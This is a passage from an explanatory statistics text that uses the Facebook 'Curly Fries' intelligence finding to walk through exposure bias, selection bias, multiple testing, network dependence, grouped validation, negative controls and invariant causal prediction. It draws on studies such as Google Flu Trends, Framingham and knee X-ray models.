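Among people with two such friends, seeing the second name raises the response from 15 to 16.5, or by 10%. Even when they see only one name, these people respond more than people with one such friend, whose response is 10. Without the experiment, people with two such friends would normally see both names, so an analyst would compare 10 with 16.5 and wrongly conclude that a second friend's example raises the response by 65%.

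In the real experiment, showing a second name increased Likes by 10.5% among people with two such friends and by 8.9% among people with three. A third name added about as much as the second, so there was no sign that people waited for several friends before joining in.

People with more friends who liked the advertised page also responded more when the advertisement named only one of them. One obvious reason is that friends are similar. Bakshy and colleagues add that a popular page has more fans among anyone's friends and may also have more appealing advertisements, and that people with many friends may respond differently from people with few. Facebook also chose which advertisements to display partly by predicting who would click, so exposure again depended on users' characteristics.

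The second experiment, with 5.7 million users, changed only a line of small grey text under an ordinary advertisement. The line gave either one friend's name or the total number of people who liked the page. Naming the friend increased Likes by 9.6% to 11.6%. People were also more likely to respond if they often communicated with the friend, even when the advertisement did not name that friend. The grey text can't have caused the difference in those cases, though the friend may have mentioned the page earlier.

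If Curly Fries had advertised this way, naming friends would probably have increased its Likes by about 10%. Targeting friends of fans may have had more effect than the names on who the new fans were, because everyone who saw a friend's name was by definition a friend of a fan. The experiments can't confirm this because they varied the names but not the audience.

### Who takes the test

The people in the 2013 study had joined Facebook, installed myPersonality and shared their data. Their average age was 25.6, and 62% were women. Only about 2% of them had also taken the intelligence test, and this selection alone could have created a correlation.

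Suppose an app has 100,000 users, of whom 10% like a certain page and 20% would score high on a test, and liking the page is unrelated to how users would score. As in the earlier selection example, users who like the page rarely take the test unless they expect to do well. Other users are equally willing to take it whatever their ability.

| Group | App users | Share who take the test | Test-takers |
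|---|---|---|---|
| Fans who would score high | 2,000 | 3% | 60 |
| Other fans | 8,000 | 1% | 80 |
| Non-fans who would score high | 18,000 | 2.5% | 450 |
| Other non-fans | 72,000 | 2.5% | 1,800 |

Among all users, 20% of fans and 20% of non-fans would score high. Among test-takers, 43% of fans score high, compared with 20% of non-fans. Held-out data would also show this link, because everyone in it took the test.

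An unrepresentative sample doesn't always create a link. Suppose instead that high ability doubles the chance of taking the test in both groups, from 1% to 2% among fans and from 2% to 4% among non-fans. High scorers would then be overrepresented among test-takers, but they would make up the same share, 33%, of fans and non-fans who took the test. *Selection bias* links two unrelated traits only if the factor by which one trait multiplies the chance of taking part depends on the other trait.

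The 2013 researchers also had the Likes of people who skipped the test, so they could have checked whether fans of Curly Fries were unusually rare among test-takers. That would not have shown whether the link came from who took the test. Fans fall from 10% of users to 5.9% of test-takers in the first example and to 5.3% in the second, but only the first example produces a link.

### The 4 a.m. blood test

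A test result appears in a patient's medical record only if someone ordered the test, and the decision to order it can be more informative than the result. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and checked whether each was alive three years later. One common test counts white blood cells, and an unusually low or high count can signal serious illness.

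| White-cell count | When the test took place | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
| Low | 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| High | 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal | less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Low | at least a year after the previous test | 97.4% |
| High | at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal count at 4 a.m. were more likely to die than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m., because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. The hour is a proxy for how ill the patient seems to be, so moving the test to the afternoon would not help anyone live longer.

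For 233 of 272 kinds of test, having the test at all was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Tested patients were usually less likely to survive than untested ones, but for 22 kinds of test, including some typical of routine check-ups, they were more likely to survive. The timing of a test, including the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test, predicted survival better than its result did for 118 of the 174 tests in which either one improved the prediction.

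These comparisons used deliberately simple models with one kind of test at a time, so they don't mean that a doctor should rely on the time of a test instead of its result. Agniel and colleagues also note that another hospital may have different routines, and that some test results do vary with the time of day. But it is easy to mistake routines for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily pattern in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body's internal clock. Later work traced at least part of the pattern to more frequent testing of the sicker patients.

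Keeping only people with plenty of data can make the problem worse. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class four of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as patients in class one, the healthiest. Studying only patients with many results therefore means studying sicker patients. The 2013 rule excluding Facebook users with fewer than two Likes was a milder filter of this kind, since it removed the least active users.

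### Checking exposure and selection

A log of what the platform displayed would let researchers compare a page's fans with people who saw the page and did not like it. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record at least how their recommender was working alongside what users did. But the logs used in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app, recorded the ranked lists that the app generated, not whether an article ever appeared on the reader's screen. If one group scrolls further down the list than another, such a log will not show that difference in exposure. On the Chinese video app, each video filled the screen and started automatically, so its log is closer to a record of what people saw.

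If the platform also recorded each person's probability of seeing the page, researchers could correct for unequal exposure by weighting. In the first example, high scorers had a 40% chance of seeing the page, so each high-scoring fan counts as 1/0.4 = 2.5 people. The others had a 20% chance, so each of the other fans counts as 1/0.2 = 5. The 80 high-scoring fans then stand for 200 people and the other 160 for 800, which makes 20% of the weighted fans high scorers, the same as in the population. Weighting doesn't work for people who had no chance of seeing the page.

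A similar check for medical records is to measure how much a model gains from the pattern of testing. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes such an analysis. It also cautions that the model's predictions apply only to cancer patients, because the data included no healthy people.

A platform could also show the page to a random sample of its users. If high scorers still liked it more often, unequal exposure on the platform could not be the whole explanation. Small experiments are less reliable for judging a new recommender. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) explains that when a platform tests a new recommender on a few users, the old one still shapes most of the data, so a full launch may turn out differently. This problem matters less when testing who likes a single page after seeing it.

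None of these checks on exposure would correct for who took the intelligence test. To do that, researchers would need to draw a random sample of Facebook users and persuade nearly all of them to take the test, including people who would never have volunteered. They could also show a curly-fries page to people who don't use Facebook, give them the same test, and see whether high scorers like the page more. Reweighting the original volunteers to match the population's age and sex would be cheaper, but it would not help if fans took the test only when they felt confident of doing well, as in the invented example.

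## Is the association there at all? Many indicators and too few independent people

Friendship, copying, exposure and selection could all link the Curly Fries page to intelligence, but there may be no link to explain. Kosinski and colleagues picked the page out of thousands because its fans had an extreme average score. A search that wide turns up extreme averages by chance, even if none of the pages is related to intelligence.

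### The luckiest of a thousand pages

Suppose that 1,000 pages are unrelated to intelligence and that each has 20 fans among the test-takers. On the usual IQ scale, scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The *standard error*, roughly the typical distance between a page's average and the true mean, is then

15/√20 = 3.4 points

About 50 of the pages will have averages more than 6.6 points from the mean, and the page with the highest average will probably be about 11 points above it. Anyone who looked only at that page would see 20 fans with an average IQ of 111, and could easily invent a reason for it.

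Ranking pages by average also favours small pages, because an average over fewer fans varies more by chance. Suppose 900 of the pages have 100 fans each among the test-takers and the other 100 have 20 each. The highest average among the larger pages would typically be about 5 points above the mean, and the highest among the smaller pages about 8 points above. So a small page would usually come first, although only a tenth of the pages are small.

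A *p-value* is the probability that an unrelated page would have an average at least as far from the mean as the one observed. With a threshold of p = 0.001, about 56 of the 55,814 pages in the 2013 data would pass even if none were related to intelligence. The 100-user threshold kept many of the 2013 pages out of the ranking, but the study's supplement doesn't include the number that remained, so outsiders can't work out how many pages to expect near the top by chance. The supplement has error bars for the fans of some popular pages, but only for personality and age, not intelligence.

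### Correcting for many tests

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm among 1,000 pages below 5%, each page has to reach p = 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The table shows how many IQ points from the mean a page's average would have to be to reach that threshold.

| Fans among the test-takers | If it were the only page tested | Among 1,000 pages | Among 55,814 pages |
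|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.0 | 35.1 | 42.5 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 13.6 | 16.5 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.4 |

Testing 56 times as many pages raises the required difference by only about a fifth, whereas having 100 fans instead of 20 more than halves it. For judging Curly Fries, not knowing how many test-takers were fans therefore matters more than not knowing how many pages were eligible. If the page had only three fans among the test-takers, no plausible average could have passed. If it had 100, a difference of 8 points would have been convincing by this standard even if every page in the data had been tested.

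The Bonferroni correction makes real differences harder to detect. Suppose a page has 100 fans who really do average 5 points above everyone else. A study that tested only that page would detect the difference 92% of the time, but one that tested 1,000 pages with the correction would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

Researchers who want a list of promising indicators and can tolerate a few mistakes often control the *false discovery rate* instead, which is the share of the list that is there by chance, averaged over many studies. Suppose 40 of 1,000 pages have p-values of 0.004 or less. If all 1,000 were unrelated to intelligence, about 1,000 × 0.004 = 4 would have p-values that low by chance, so roughly a tenth of the 40 are probably false. If only 20 pages had passed, those 4 would be a fifth of the list, and a researcher aiming for a tenth would need a stricter threshold. The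 usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the longest list that meets the target.

A false discovery rate describes a whole list, so it can't show whether any single entry is real. The 2013 list for high intelligence probably contains some real associations. Its ten entries include *The Colbert Report* and *The Daily Show*, two satirical news programmes with similar audiences, and the list for low intelligence includes two country acts, Jason Aldean and Lady Antebellum. Such similar pages would rarely appear together by chance when there are thousands to choose from. But similar pages also share fans, so a handful of clever people who liked both programmes could have raised both averages. Either way, the other entries provide little evidence about Curly Fries, which doesn't resemble them.

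A *permutation test* can take shared fans into account. The researcher leaves everyone's Likes as they are, shuffles the test scores among the test-takers at random, recalculates every page's average and notes the highest. A thousand shuffles show how high the top average tends to be when no page has any link to the scores. If the real top average is higher than the top average in at least 950 of the shuffles, it passes at the 5% level. The test needs no formula to correct for the number of pages, because every shuffle repeats the whole search with the same number of fans per page and the same overlaps between pages. Anyone with the 2013 data could run it in minutes, but no result for intelligence seems to have been published.

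Shuffling can also isolate one kind of indicator. In *What Do Digital Traces Predict?*, Konca and Mehler (2026) tried to predict how well university students answered questions that required searching the web, such as whether phone masts are a health risk. To test whether the order in which students visited pages was informative, they calculated order-based features from the real order, then calculated the same features from 32 random reorderings of each student's pages and averaged them. Models with the real order did not predict significantly better than models with the shuffled one. None of the 12 main tests they had named in advance was significant.

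Such care is unusual in their field. They cite a 2018 review in which Gardner and Brooks examined 87 prediction experiments on online courses. The researchers compared models without any significance test in 52 of the experiments, and they did not correct for the number of comparisons in any of them.

### Why the top of a ranking shrinks

Even a page with a real link to intelligence will probably look less impressive in a second sample. Its average in the first sample was partly real and partly luck, and pages at the top of a ranking have mostly had good luck. If the real differences between pages follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation τ, and SE is the standard error, the best guess for a page's next result is

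expected difference on retest = observed difference × τ²/(τ² + SE²)

The crud factor suggests that the real differences are rarely exactly zero, so suppose τ is 2 points. A page with 20 fans that averaged 11 points above the mean would then average only about 3 points above it in a new sample of fans, even if nothing about the page or its fans had changed. If the 11-point average had come from 100 fans, the new average would be 7 points above the mean.

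Researchers can avoid the exaggeration by ranking the pages on half of the people and measuring the top pages on the other half. In 2013, the researchers used a similar held-out test for the model's predictions, but they didn't report one for single pages. Such a test would also have been weak, since each half would have contained only 675 people with intelligence scores and half the fans of any page.

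Nobody appears to have published a retest of the curly-fries association since. Stillwell was cautious about it from the start. The Week's *Facebook* quotes him telling the Los Angeles Times that "We haven't come up with a reason", and gives "statistical noise" as a possible explanation. A proper retest would need test-takers who were not among the original 1,350, and Likes from before the publicity changed who liked the page. Until someone does this, chance remains a possible explanation, and probably the one to rule out first.

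### Google Flu Trends

Google used the same kind of search to build Google Flu Trends, a well-known public service. It used people's search queries to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically arrived two weeks late. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reports that the developers looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points.

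Some of the matches had nothing to do with illness. Searches about high school basketball rose and fell with the flu because both happen mostly in winter. The developers removed such terms by hand. Lazer and colleagues think the developers should have seen these terms as a sign that the model was *overfitting*, which means matching accidental patterns in the data used to build it.

If the 1,152 points had been independent, the best of 50 million unrelated terms would have reached a correlation of only about 0.16, so the number of terms alone doesn't explain the problem. But flu figures from neighbouring weeks are similar, and one winter looks much like the next, so the points carried far less information than their number suggests. If they were equivalent to only 30 independent points, the best unrelated term would reach about 0.8. Terms for things that happen every winter are more likely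 to match the flu figures, even if they have nothing to do with flu.

The basketball searches were a usable proxy for flu as long as flu came in winter. Lazer and colleagues call the original version of Google Flu Trends "part flu detector, part winter detector". It completely missed the 2009 pandemic, which a new strain, H1N1, caused outside the usual flu season.

Google's engineers updated the model that year, and the new version had a different fault. It estimated too much flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and overshot the 2011–12 season by more than 50%. In February 2013 *Nature* reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Lazer and colleagues compared its average error with those of two alternatives:

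| Method | Average error, in percentage points of doctor visits |
|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 0.486 |
| Projection from older CDC figures | 0.311 |
| Both combined, with Google's recent errors taken into account | 0.232 |

A simple projection from old official figures was more accurate than the search-based estimates. Combining the two gave an error a quarter lower than the projection's, so the searches did contain useful information. One week's error in Google's estimates also helped to predict the next week's, and Google could have corrected for this.

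Overfitting explains the 2009 failure better than it explains the later overestimates. For those, Lazer and colleagues mainly suspect changes to the search engine. Google announced in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". In Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short*, Lazer gives the example of someone who searches for flu symptoms and gets a prompt to search for flu vaccines. Such prompts can increase flu-related searches even when flu cases have not increased.

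The evidence for this is indirect, because Google never published the 45 search terms in the model. Lazer and colleagues used another Google tool to find terms that followed similar patterns. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors, as one would expect if the new suggestions had encouraged them. But Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so it isn't hard to find one that fits. The main rival explanation, that alarming news led healthy people to search for flu, is weaker. It might explain one bad season but is unlikely to explain two years of errors, and the model had worked adequately during earlier scares.

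### When the people are not independent

People who know one another can carry less information than their number suggests, just as weeks in the same winter do. Suppose that a page's 20 fans among the test-takers belong to four circles of five friends, and that the scores of friends in the same circle correlate at 0.3. For estimating the fans' average, they are worth only

20/(1 + 4 × 0.3) = 9 independent people

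The standard error rises from 3.4 points to 5.0, and the highest of 1,000 unrelated pages would be about 16 points above the mean instead of 11. The permutation test described above would not reveal this, because shuffling the scores breaks up the groups of similar friends.

Lee and Ogburn (2019), in *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference*, studied this kind of similarity between connected people, which they call *network dependence*. It can arise through homophily or copying. In one set of simulations, they gave every person in a network two unrelated values, X and Y, each of which tended to be similar among neighbours. They then estimated the effect of X on Y with an ordinary regression, which assumes that people are independent, and calculated a 95% interval. If that assumption holds, about 95% of such intervals contain the true effect, which here was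 zero. They did this 500 times at each level of dependence.

| Dependence | Intervals that contained zero | Estimated standard error | Actual spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| none in Y | 94.8% | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| weak | 88.6% | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| moderate | 79.2% | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| strong | 71.0% | 0.031 | 0.074 |

With strong dependence, 29% of the intervals wrongly excluded zero, nearly six times as many as should have. The regression's estimated standard error stayed the same throughout, so it did not reflect the problem. The information in a sample varies with the inverse square of the spread of the estimates, and (0.031/0.074)² is about 0.18, so the data contained as much information as roughly a sixth as many independent people would have provided. That fraction may be slightly too low, because a few very large errors evidently inflated the spread. If the estimates had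 followed a bell curve with a spread of 0.074, only 59% of the intervals would have included zero, but 71% did. Calculating from the 71% instead gives a little under a third as many people.

In the first row, Lee and Ogburn shuffled Y but left X as it was in the case of strong dependence. The intervals were still accurate, so the problem arises only when both variables follow the network. For the Curly Fries result to have this problem, both the page's fans and test scores would have to cluster among friends.

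If a page spreads through friends, many of its fans will be friends with one another, almost by definition. *Schools are segregated by educational outcomes in the digital space* (Smirnov, 2018) provides the closest evidence that friends' scores are also related. Smirnov used the friendships of 36,951 fifteen-year-olds on VK, a Russian social network similar to Facebook, to find which of 590 schools in Saint Petersburg had the most ties to one another. A school's exam results correlated at 0.47 with the average results of the 20 schools closest to it in online friendships, but at 0.01 with those of the 20 schools nearest on the map. These are averages for whole schools, which usually correlate more strongly than individual scores do, and a Russian school exam is not a reasoning test. Even so, the scores of Facebook friends are probably related.

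How much this matters for the 2013 study depends on how many of the 1,350 test-takers knew one another, which nobody has reported. If their data had been as dependent as in the last row of the table, they would have provided about as much information as 240 independent people. The real loss was probably much smaller, because the volunteers came from all over the United States. A single page is more vulnerable than the sample as a whole, since its few fans among the test-takers could well have come from one college.

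### How this differs from a shared cause

Lee and Ogburn give an extreme example of two independent variables that always look correlated. People stand in a row, and one coin flip decides whether X rises or falls steadily along it. A separate coin flip decides the same for Y. X and Y are independent because the flips are, yet every possible data set has a strong correlation, positive half the time and negative the other half. A researcher with one row of people has in effect observed only two coin flips, however long the row is.

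A shared cause would push the correlation in the same direction every time. In the simulations with network dependence, the errors were large but went both ways, and the average estimate over 500 runs was within 0.002 of zero. For comparison, Lee and Ogburn took a real network of people whose health records they had and simulated a variable that tended to be higher in people with more social ties, so that the number of ties acted as a shared cause. When they used this variable to predict blood pressure and three other outcomes, the estimates were centred away from zero, and adjusting for the number of ties brought the centre back to zero.

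Adjusting for network dependence works only if the researcher knows almost exactly how similar each pair of people is. When Lee and Ogburn gave a statistical model the true pattern of similarity in their simulated data, it largely removed the false associations, but even slight mistakes in the pattern made the confidence intervals less accurate again. Data from a second, separate network are more useful, because chance associations there arise independently of those in the first.

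### Moran's I and the Framingham study

Researchers who know who is connected to whom can at least test for dependence. Lee and Ogburn adapted *Moran's I*, a statistic that geographers use to measure whether nearby places are alike. If d is a person's distance from the average, the simplest version for a network is

I = (average of dᵢ × dⱼ over pairs of friends) / (average of d² over everyone)

The product dᵢ × dⱼ is positive if two friends are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides. In a large network without dependence, I is therefore close to zero.

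In a small example, four people score 110, 106, 94 and 90, so their distances d from the average are 10, 6, −6 and −10. The two high scorers are friends, and so are the two low scorers. Multiplying the distances within each pair gives 60 both times, the average of d² is 68, and I = 60/68 = 0.88. To judge whether that is more than luck, the test shuffles the scores and keeps the friendships fixed. Four scores can form two pairs in only three ways, which give values of 0.88, −0.88 and −1. A third of all shuffles therefore match the observed value, so four people are far too few to establish anything. In Lee and Ogburn's simulations with 200 people in a network, the test detected dependence almost 90% of the time in the cases where dependence did the most damage. However, a low value of I doesn't prove that people are independent.

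Lee and Ogburn applied the test to the Framingham Heart Study, the source of much of what doctors know about the risks of heart disease. Since 1948 it has followed more than 15,000 people from one town in Massachusetts. They include close to a quarter of the town's population and members of more than 1,500 extended families. Researchers have published over 3,000 papers from the data, nearly all with methods that assume the people are independent of one another.

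Because the records include family members, spouses and neighbours, Lee and Ogburn could rerun some of these analyses and calculate I. The table gives I in standard deviations above its expected value if there were no dependence, in which case anything above about 1.6 would be unusual. The residuals are what remains of the outcome after subtracting the model's prediction, and they need to be independent for the model's margins of error to hold.

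| Analysis | Outcome | Predictor | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass index and mass of the heart's main chamber, men | 2.26 | 1.64 | 1.12 |
| The same, women | 2.23 | 1.19 | 2.08 |
| A sibling's obesity and a person's own | 7.10 | 15.91 | 2.76 |

The last row comes from a 2007 paper in which Christakis and Fowler argued that obesity spreads between friends and relatives. Siblings would be expected to resemble each other in weight, but the residuals were dependent too, so the original margins of error were probably too narrow. The evidence in the other two rows is weaker. Lee and Ogburn interpret both as signs of dependence, although the residuals for men were well within the range of chance.

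They took the first five suitable medical papers they found and presented the two with the strongest evidence of dependence in their main text. This is itself a selection from the top of a ranking, though they also reported moderate evidence in the other three. They say that the test can undermine an assumption but can't show that a finding is false. Studies of other populations have confirmed many of the Framingham findings, such as the link between smoking and heart disease, and an accident of one town's social network would not have reappeared elsewhere.

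### Friends on both sides of the split

A held-out test may not guard against all these accidents if the researcher splits a network of friends at random, because most of the people held out will have friends in the training data.

Suppose 1,000 test-takers belong to 40 circles of 25 friends. Circles differ in their average intelligence, and these differences account for 20% of the variation in scores. Each circle also has its own favourite pages, which it picked up by chance. A model can then recognise a person's circle from their Likes and use the average score of the circle's other members as its prediction. In a random ten-way split like the one in 2013, about 22 of those members will be in the training data, and the predictions will correlate with the real scores at about 0.41, slightly above the 2013 model's 0.39. But these pages don't predict the intelligence of anyone outside the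 40 circles, so if the researcher holds out whole circles instead, the correlation falls to about zero.

The random split is fine if the model will only make predictions for members of the same circles, but it doesn't show how well the model would work for strangers. Close friends probably contributed little to the 0.39, since 1,350 volunteers in a country the size of the United States would rarely have been in the same circle. Larger groups are harder to rule out. Test-takers from the same university or town would have ended up on both sides of the split, and a page could have helped the model just because it was popular at one university.

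A *grouped* held-out test puts each group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data. The groups have to match how people are connected. Splitting by region is easy and separates most friends, because friendships become rarer with distance. But in Saint Petersburg, schools with similar results were connected online without being neighbours, so a split by district would have left many of those connections in place. There it would be better to divide the friendship network into communities with few ties between them. Grouped tests also give less precise results, since ten universities provide only ten independent tests of the model.

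*Generalizable prediction of academic performance from short texts on social media* (2019) tests a model on new groups. The model learned to predict scores on PISA, an international school test, from the VK posts of students in a Russian national panel. The paper then applies the model to the posts of 154,637 other users, ranks their schools and universities by predicted score, and compares the ranking with one based on real exam results. Another test used tweets instead of VK posts. The model could rank schools well and still be inaccurate for individual students, because errors largely cancel out in a school's average.

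Data can be grouped by task as well as by person. In the study of web searching, each student worked on one or two of four tasks, and some tasks may produce higher scores than others. Suppose the average score is 40 on one task and 60 on another, with a standard deviation of 10 within each. A model that identifies the task from the pages a student visited, and predicts that task's average for everyone, will have a correlation of 0.71 with the real scores, even though its predictions don't distinguish good students from bad ones. Konca and Mehler therefore calculated correlations within each task, and left one task and all its students out of training at a time. Pooling the tasks had made the correlations substantially higher, especially for factual correctness. On the tasks left out, the pages that students consulted had no significant association with how well they did relative to others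 on the same task. One representation of the text still had a modest correlation with the general quality of answers.

Lee and Ogburn suggest comparing estimates from separate networks, or from different regions of one network. For a single page, this can be very simple. With enough test-takers, a researcher could divide the United States into ten regions and compare the average scores of Curly Fries fans and other people in each. If the page had no link to intelligence and chance differences were independent across regions, fans would score higher in at least nine of the ten only about 1% of the time. Such a result would make luck and local copying unlikely explanations, but a shared cause such as education could still explain why fans scored higher in every region.

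## Testing whether an indicator is causal

Even if fans of Curly Fries scored higher in all ten regions, the Like could still be only a proxy. In the invented example with five users, adding Curly Fries to someone's Likes raises the predicted test score by 1, because that is the page's weight, but does not improve the person's reasoning. A real cause of a trait can also have no weight in a model if other indicators already carry the same information. An indicator's weight is therefore poor evidence of whether it affects people, so its effect on the prediction and its effect on the person need separate tests.

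### Assigning the Like at random

A randomised experiment, like the coin-flip one described at the start, is the most direct way to test whether the page affects scores. It would need people who have never seen the page, and a few months between the coin flips and the reasoning test so that any effect has time to appear.

The researchers have to assign the proposed cause itself. If the hypothesis is that the page's visual puzzles improve reasoning, the proposed cause is reading the posts, and paying people to click Like would show no effect even if the hypothesis were true.

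Small effects need large experiments. Suppose that following the page raises scores by 1 IQ point, or a fifteenth of a standard deviation. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 1² ≈ 3,500 people

Many people would also ignore an invitation to follow a page about fries. Comparing only those who accept with those who got no invitation would bring back self-selection, so researchers compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't:

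effect of following = difference in average score / difference in the share who follow

If 20% of the invited people follow the page and nobody else does, a 1-point effect appears as a 0.2-point difference between the groups. Detecting that takes 25 times as many people, or about 88,000 per group. The formula also assumes that the invitation affects scores only by getting people to follow the page.

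The opposite direction is harder to test because researchers can't assign people a level of intelligence. They could coach a random half of the participants on reasoning puzzles and compare how many people in each half later like the page, but coaching probably improves test scores more than reasoning.

### The same person before and after

Without an experiment, researchers can compare people with their earlier selves. Suppose a group of users take the test twice, a year apart, and some of them like the page in between. Those who like it average 108 on the first test and 111 on the second, while the others average 100 and then 103. Both groups gain 3 points, perhaps from practice, so liking the page apparently has no effect on scores. An analyst with only the second test would see an 8-point gap but couldn't tell that it existed before the users liked the page.

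The comparison works because a person's stable characteristics affect both scores equally and cancel out:

change in score = b × change in Like + practice + noise

Here b is the effect of the Like. Family background cancels even if nobody recorded it, which is an advantage over adjusting for measured causes. Causes that change during the year do not cancel, such as starting college, which may lead someone to discover the page and also make them better at reasoning tests.

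Changes in scores are also noisy. If people's first and second scores correlate at about 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points, so the average change for 100 new fans has a standard error of almost 1 point.

A more serious limit is that the comparison can miss a causal link in the other direction, from intelligence to the Like. If intelligence is stable and leads people to like the page, it is as high before the click as after, so the result is zero even though the Like is a causal signal.

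### Outcomes the indicator can't affect

A *negative control* is an outcome that the indicator could not plausibly affect. If the two are still associated, something other than an effect of the indicator must explain it, and may also explain the association that researchers care about. For Curly Fries, a good negative control is a reasoning test that people took before they liked the page. If the fans already scored 8 points higher on that test, liking the page did not cause the gap. A shared cause could explain it, or intelligence could have led people to like the page.

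Researchers can also use an implausible target to check a whole model. In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling did so with more than 25,000 knee X-rays (Popular Science, *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*). They trained a simple image-recognition network, ResNet18, to predict which patients avoided refried beans or beer. Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The *AUC* is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen abstainer above a randomly chosen non-abstainer, so guessing gives 0.5.

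A patient's knee presumably contains no trace of whether they eat beans, but an X-ray of it contains traces of where and how it was taken. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* mentions differences in X-ray equipment and clinical site markers. One such cue can be enough to predict better than chance. If 63% of patients who avoided beans but only 37% of other patients went to a particular clinic, a model that recognised only the clinic would have an AUC of 0.63.

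Attempts to remove these cues mostly failed because the networks then picked up others. Hill and colleagues also found that a network could predict the year an X-ray was taken. In a passage quoted in Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, they cautioned that a model's ability to learn such a variable "merely establishes potential". A network trained to detect arthritis might not use the year at all.

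Beer is not a perfect negative control, since a knee may reveal a patient's sex and build, and both are related to drinking. It is harder to explain the result for beans that way. Some associations found by such networks may be causal, so *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a commentary on the language of medical AI that cites the study, goes too far when it states that they are not. But an AUC of 0.73 is clearly no evidence of a causal link if a network can reach it for beer.

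Researchers could run a similar check on the 2013 data by training a model to predict the month in which each person installed myPersonality, which has no obvious connection to taste. The model would probably succeed, because different pages were popular at different times. If average test scores also varied by month, some pages would predict intelligence merely by indicating the date.

### Relations that survive a change of setting

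Sometimes nobody can run an experiment, but conditions already differ, as when countries have different schools or Facebook changes its feed. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, showed how to use such differences to look for causes. Their method relies on the fact that if we know all the direct causes of an outcome, their relation to the outcome stays the same when something else in the system changes.

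An invented example has three variables, each measured as a distance from its average. Schooling affects test scores, and test scores affect how many science pages a person likes:

score = schooling + noise

science pages = score + noise

Both kinds of noise have variance 1. Schooling has variance 1 in country A but is more unequal in country B, where its variance is 4. Everything else is the same. An analyst who doesn't know the causes tries every set of predictors for the score and checks whether the regression is the same in both countries.

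| Predictors | Weights in A | Unexplained variance in A | Weights in B | Unexplained variance in B | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 2 | – | 5 | no |
| schooling | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| science pages | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 | no |
| both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | yes |

Schooling alone passes, and so does schooling with science pages. *Invariant causal prediction* keeps only the variables that appear in every passing set, which here leaves schooling, the true cause.

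Suppose that country B has the same schooling as A, but Facebook promotes science pages there at random, which raises the noise in the Facebook variable to 4. Schooling then passes the test, and so does the empty set, because scores vary equally in both countries. No variable is in both sets, so the method doesn't identify any cause, which is uninformative but not wrong. With real data, the analyst rejects a set only if the difference between settings is statistically significant. If the assumptions hold and each set is tested at the 5% level, the method identifies a false cause at most 5% of the time.

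The main assumption is that no setting changes the outcome directly. If schools in country B also coached pupils for the test, even the regression on schooling would differ between the countries. Peters and colleagues also mostly assume that no hidden factor affects both the outcome and its predictors, and for simplicity they concentrate on linear relations. The method does not require knowing what changed between settings, so it is useful for data that did not come from a designed experiment.

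The test was applied to measurements of gene activity in yeast, taken with and without other genes switched off. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in the altered cells, so the empty set of causes failed the test. The difference was no longer significant after accounting for the activity of a second gene, YPL273W. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause of the first one's activity, though other sets of genes could also pass.

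To use the method on Curly Fries, researchers would need data on people's Likes, test scores and education from several countries or years. If education affected both scores and whether people liked the page, and no other direct cause of scores varied, the relation between scores and education would be the same in every country or year. The relation between scores and liking the page, without accounting for education, would probably change.

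### Why training for invariance often fails

Checking every set of predictors is impossible with 55,814 pages. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which looks for invariant relations while training a model. As *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) explains, IRM looks for a representation of the data on which one classifier is the best choice in every setting at once. The practical version minimises

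Σₑ [Rₑ + λ(dRₑ/dw)²]

Rₑ is the model's error in setting e, and w, fixed at 1, multiplies the model's output. If the derivative of Rₑ with respect to w isn't zero, scaling the output up or down would improve predictions in that setting, so the model isn't the best one there. λ sets the weight of the penalty for a nonzero derivative.

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) gives a regression example in which the invariant predictor is also the causal one. But the example with two countries shows how the idea can go wrong. Schooling and science pages together gave the same regression in A and B, with half the unexplained variance of schooling alone. Training that rewards both accuracy and invariance will therefore keep the science pages. In a third country, where the noise in science pages has variance 9, the average squared error of that model is

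0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5

It would be 1 with schooling alone. The training settings never differed in how people come to like science pages, so nothing in the data indicated that the relation was fragile.

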